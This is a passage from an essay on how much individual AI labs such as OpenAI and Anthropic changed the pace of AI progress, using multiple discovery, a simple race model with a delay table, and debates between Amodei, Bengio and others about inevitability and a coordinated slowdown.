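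In every case somebody else had the central idea or a usable substitute, sometimes before the group that became famous for it. By that measure, deep learning ideas were found more than once at least as often as the inventions on Potter's list. But these six cases, like those on Potter's list, are all famous successes, so they can't include a good idea that nobody had.

Far fewer groups were ready to turn the ideas into something people used than had come up with them. At least five people found backpropagation, but the field adopted it only after one group's experiments. Three groups published scaling laws, and one of them paid to train a model with 175 billion parameters.

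Google is the clearest example, because it invented the transformer and had more money and processors than OpenAI. In a talk at Stanford (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025), co-founder Sergey Brin said Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting after the transformer paper. He added that the company was too scared to release chatbots because they say dumb things, and that "OpenAI ran with it" (Search Engine Land, *Google ‘messed up’ by underinvesting in AI*). Brin was speaking with hindsight, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his own company's mistake.

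### Three ways to remove a lab

People who ask what would have happened without a particular lab could mean any of three things:

- Nobody founds the lab, but its people work elsewhere.
- The lab and its people are both absent.
- A whole lineage is absent, meaning the lab and the other labs that its former staff founded.

OpenAI is a good test, because it was behind three of the six advances and several of its people went on to start rivals.

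If nobody had founded OpenAI, many of its researchers would probably have been at Google, where Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei had both worked. Their ideas would hardly have been delayed. Cottier thought that Google and DeepMind lacked only the insight that very large language models would be so useful, which these researchers had. But they would have had to persuade managers who preferred to use the processors for translation or Go, and OpenAI had bet on scale partly because it couldn't win any other way. A model like GPT-3 might have arrived on time or up to a year late. The public might have waited longer for a chatbot, since Google had already built one by January 2020 and not released it. Progress might instead have been faster with Sutskever and the transformer's inventors at the same company.

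The delay would be longer if the lab's people were missing too. The one-year estimate for GPT-3 assumes that OpenAI had already built GPT-2, which rivals used as a starting point. For RLHF, removing OpenAI's people would remove both Christiano and his most likely replacement, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper three years before OpenAI opened in December 2015. If he had never been born, AlexNet would therefore be in doubt too, which is a much larger change than removing OpenAI.

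Removing the lineage would remove several of today's leading competitors. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with a group of colleagues who had seen early how much scale would matter, and they founded Anthropic, as he recounted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Sutskever stayed as chief scientist until 2024, then founded Safe Superintelligence. Elon Musk's xAI is less directly connected. Musk co-founded OpenAI, helped recruit Sutskever, left a few years later and then started xAI to compete with OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023).

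The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP show that the effect of a removal depends on whether it takes out one company or a whole lineage. Removing OpenAI or Anthropic alone would have left the other's proof, but both companies belong to one lineage. Without that lineage, neither proof would exist, and there is no sign that Google or a Chinese company had a third.

The race model shows how quickly such losses grow. Suppose five labs each have a discovery rate of 0.2 a year, and removing some of them doesn't change the rate of the others.

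| Labs missing | Average wait | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | None |
| 1 | 1.25 years | 3 months |
| 2 | 1.7 years | 8 months |
| 3 | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 5 years | 4 years |
| 5 | No discovery | No limit |

Each additional lab removed has a larger effect than the one before, so removing a lineage with three of the five labs has six times the effect of removing a single lab.

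One can trace a lineage back almost without limit. Removing everyone Hinton trained or influenced would delay deep learning a great deal, but that delay would not show how important any single lab is.

### Rivals that the leader created

The two assassins in the philosophers' example arrive separately. If the first had recruited the second, he would not be a backup, because he would not have come without her. Similarly, a runner-up limits the delay from removing the leader only if it would have existed and worked in the same direction without the leader.

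OpenAI fails this test as a backup for Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message of 25 May 2015 in which Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a message from two other founders saying Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". DeepMind seems to have taken the new rival seriously from the start. Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI, to try to kill the new lab.

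If Google had never bought DeepMind or led the field, its most important competitor, OpenAI, might not have existed. Anthropic likewise depended on OpenAI, because its founders had learned to train very large models there.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader, and the next group is three years behind. If the rival would certainly have existed without the leader, losing the leader costs six months. If there is only an even chance that it would have existed, the expected delay is

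½ × 6 months + ½ × 36 months = 21 months

The observed gap is still six months, so dates alone can't distinguish the two situations.

Some runners-up would have existed without the leader but took their direction from it. DeepSeek and Moonshot would have been training language models in late 2024 whatever OpenAI did, but both set out to match o1. GPT-3 had given DeepMind a similar push. For rivals like these, the relevant figure is how long they would have taken to choose the same project unprompted, which is usually much harder to estimate than how long they took to finish it.

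A rival that once depended on another lab can later become a backup for it. Anthropic has its own models, money and staff, so it would carry on if OpenAI closed. Closing a lab in 2026 would probably delay the field much less than never having founded it.

### What a count of discoverers leaves out

Simultaneous inventions are evidence about who could have had an idea, but not about several other ways a lab can change the pace or direction of a field.

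One thing that would change is the investment the lab attracts. Habryka and Christiano disagreed about how far ChatGPT sped up AI by attracting money and attention, and their disagreement would have been the same if ten other groups had thought of RLHF. Reputation can attract money even without a product. By November 2025 Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion while the public knew little else about it, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Investors were presumably paying for Sutskever's record at Toronto and OpenAI. An unknown group with the same ideas could not have raised that sum.

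A lab also pushes its rivals to work harder. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT caught Google off guard after Google had led AI research for years. By February 2025 Brin was recommending that staff come to the office at least every weekday and calling 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity. Google's improvement then alarmed OpenAI, which declared a "code red" that December to improve ChatGPT. Without either company, the other would probably have worked less hard. Lee and Wilde's model of research races, in which companies spend less when they have fewer rivals, fits this better than Loury's.

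Publicity can speed up safety work as well as AI development. Yoshua Bengio, whose group introduced an attention mechanism for machine translation in 2014, spent years playing down colleagues' warnings about AI. He writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he could no longer do so after ChatGPT showed him the field was much further along than he had assumed. He has worked on reducing the risks ever since. If Google had built an equally capable chatbot instead and kept it private, AI would have attracted less investment and might also have caused less alarm.

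Finally, labs influence the form AI systems take, including their safety practices. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, rests much of the case for his company on this influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in that practice. This is his own account and nobody has measured the effect, but it is a plausible way for one lab to change how its rivals behave.

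The argument also fits awkwardly with the claim that a lab makes little difference to the pace of AI progress. If rivals watch Anthropic closely enough to copy its safety practices, they also watch what its models can do. Amodei accepts this, writing that leading the field makes it easier to pull others upward, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

### How small delays add up

OpenAI's three advances came one after another, so their delays could have accumulated. Without the company and its people, a model like GPT-3 might have come a year late, RLHF on large models one to two years late, and reasoning models six months to a year late. If each advance had required the one before it, reasoning models would have arrived two and a half to four years late.

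But the work overlapped. Someone could have developed RLHF on smaller models while waiting for a large one, as OpenAI did. Reasoning models needed a capable language model to start from, but not a popular chatbot. If all three delays had run in parallel, the total delay would have been equal to the longest one, which was one to two years.

A late field also gets cheaper computing. Schmidhuber's figures imply that prices fall 1.6-fold each year, so a field running two years late could buy about 2.6 times as much compute for the same money, and might take the next step faster. But without ChatGPT, companies might also have spent less on processors and hired fewer people, so each later step would have taken longer.

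Given these opposing effects, one to three years seems a fair guess for how much later reasoning models would have arrived without OpenAI and its people. Removing the whole lineage would add more delay, mostly after 2021, when Anthropic became a competitor. The delay to AGI would be shorter if the field later made up some of the lost time.

### Why a short delay can matter

The timing of a discovery matters even if its arrival is certain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei explains his impatience for progress by recalling that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived just a few years later. Someone would have found that cure eventually, but finding it sooner could have saved his father.

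The same essay argues for going more slowly. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, provided developers used the time to make the models safer. Most of the gaps in the table of six advances are about that long, so a delay that looks negligible in a history of technology could matter a great deal for safety.

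How useful a delay is depends on when it comes. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a one-year delay to GPT-3 would have added less than a year of useful safety research, because the research would have started later too. Governments and the public might still have used the year, since they don't need a capable model to write laws or train inspectors. A year's delay in 2026 would help researchers more, because they now have capable models to study.

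### "Others will do so nearly as fast"

Leaders of frontier labs have argued that AI is inevitable since the first such labs were founded. Altman did so in his 2015 message, and Amodei made a stronger version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation, and that powerful AI was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. He argued that if one company held back, others would build it "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going.

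By September he was calling for the industry to slow down, and in November he set out legislation to require it. But he has kept the central claim. His latest essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

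The six advances support part of this. Several companies now have similar abilities, and two of them published proofs of the same famous conjecture within four hours of each other. If one company stopped today, progress could well continue "nearly as fast". The claim that AI almost emerges by itself has much weaker support. By early 2020, DeepMind and Google had each used roughly as much compute on something else as GPT-3 required, but neither built such a model until OpenAI had shown them one.

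Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to begin it. This concedes that there is a choice about timing, which is very important if a year or two matters as much as Amodei now thinks.

The claim about authoritarian countries has a similar gap. Chinese companies would certainly continue without American ones, but not necessarily at the same speed. They have learned from American announcements and, if the US government is right, from the outputs of American models. Amodei himself proposes denying them chips, which he thinks would slow them by a few years and give democratic countries time to be careful.

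Anthropic has a large stake in the argument. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' essays, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to go public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but argues that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He thinks technology develops where there is money to be made, and that regulation changes where that is.

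### Bengio's reply

On 8 October 2026 Bengio published an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", asking those who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. A few weeks earlier Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and said that an "atmosphere of almost resignation" kept his colleagues there. He said they accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible.

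Bengio considers two versions of the race argument. One is that the United States must automate AI research before China does. The other is that each American company must do so before its rivals, because only it would use the result morally. He rejects both, arguing that neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build such systems safely.

This is an objection to the claim that who builds powerful AI matters enough to justify joining in, not to the claim that somebody else would build it. Amodei thinks it matters enormously who builds it, because the risk depends on how carefully a company trains, tests and if necessary withholds its models. The "better us than them" argument depends on both a rival being close behind and a large difference in safety between the two companies, and the history of multiple discovery is evidence only about the first.

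Bengio grants that people have real reasons to stay, especially the information and resources available inside the companies. If careful people leave and less careful ones replace them, the systems could become more dangerous without arriving any later. But he thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the aim of shipping the next model. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he similarly blames competition, which he says pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Neither man can show what the labs would have done without their safety staff.

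Where researchers go after leaving a lab may matter more than their departure. Bengio wants them to join projects such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He is recruiting for his own organisation, so he has an interest too, but his argument fits the race model. In that model, losing one of 20 equal groups delays a discovery by about five days, while adding a third group to a field of two brings one forward by ten months. If hundreds of teams are improving language models and only a handful are trying LawZero's approach, a researcher who moves might barely slow the larger field and still help the smaller one considerably. That depends on whether LawZero's approach is promising, which we can't learn from the model.

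### When every runner-up reasons alike

In the race between five equal labs, each chief executive could truthfully say that dropping out would delay the discovery by only three months. If four of them dropped out for that reason, the delay would be four years. If all five did, there would be no discovery. Each executive assumes that the other four labs will keep working, so "somebody else would do it" can be true of each lab without being true of all five together.

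Believing that nobody can stop AI also makes it harder to stop. Altman believed this and concluded that he should help start another company to build it. Anthropic's founders made a similar decision five years later. Each new company was a real competitor, which gave the existing ones another reason to think that stopping was pointless.

Merton took multiples as evidence that scientists who have never met respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. Such forces can lead many people to hold back from a problem as well as to start on it. In September 2026, on the day Amodei's call for slower development appeared, the four biggest labs all endorsed the idea within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. A month and a half earlier, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies had asked the American government to help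 develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. The 1,386 signatories at the published count included Sutskever and Schulman. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Many of the likely runners-up say they would rather go more slowly if the others do too. That makes a joint slowdown more plausible than the history of invention would suggest, because Bell and Gray had no way to agree to wait. But it is still far from assured. Amodei notes that some of the most useful kinds of agreement between companies are legally difficult without government support. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the labs' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. An agreement among American companies would also leave out the Chinese ones, and each remaining lab would have more to gain by breaking it.

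People who reason alike also tend to overlook the same things. In 2023 Sutskever told Patel that companies' research was converging on near-term work, and would diverge on longer-term ideas until one of them paid off and everybody converged again. He expected rediscovery to take longer than it used to because companies were publishing less. Half a dozen other labs might therefore be close behind the first to take an obvious next step, but none will be close behind on an idea they all consider unpromising, as was nearly the case with very large language models in 2019.

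The same can happen with safety. Bengio writes that he used to think of catastrophic risk as a remote problem that others were bound to solve in time. If every researcher had relied on the others in this way, nobody would have worked on it.
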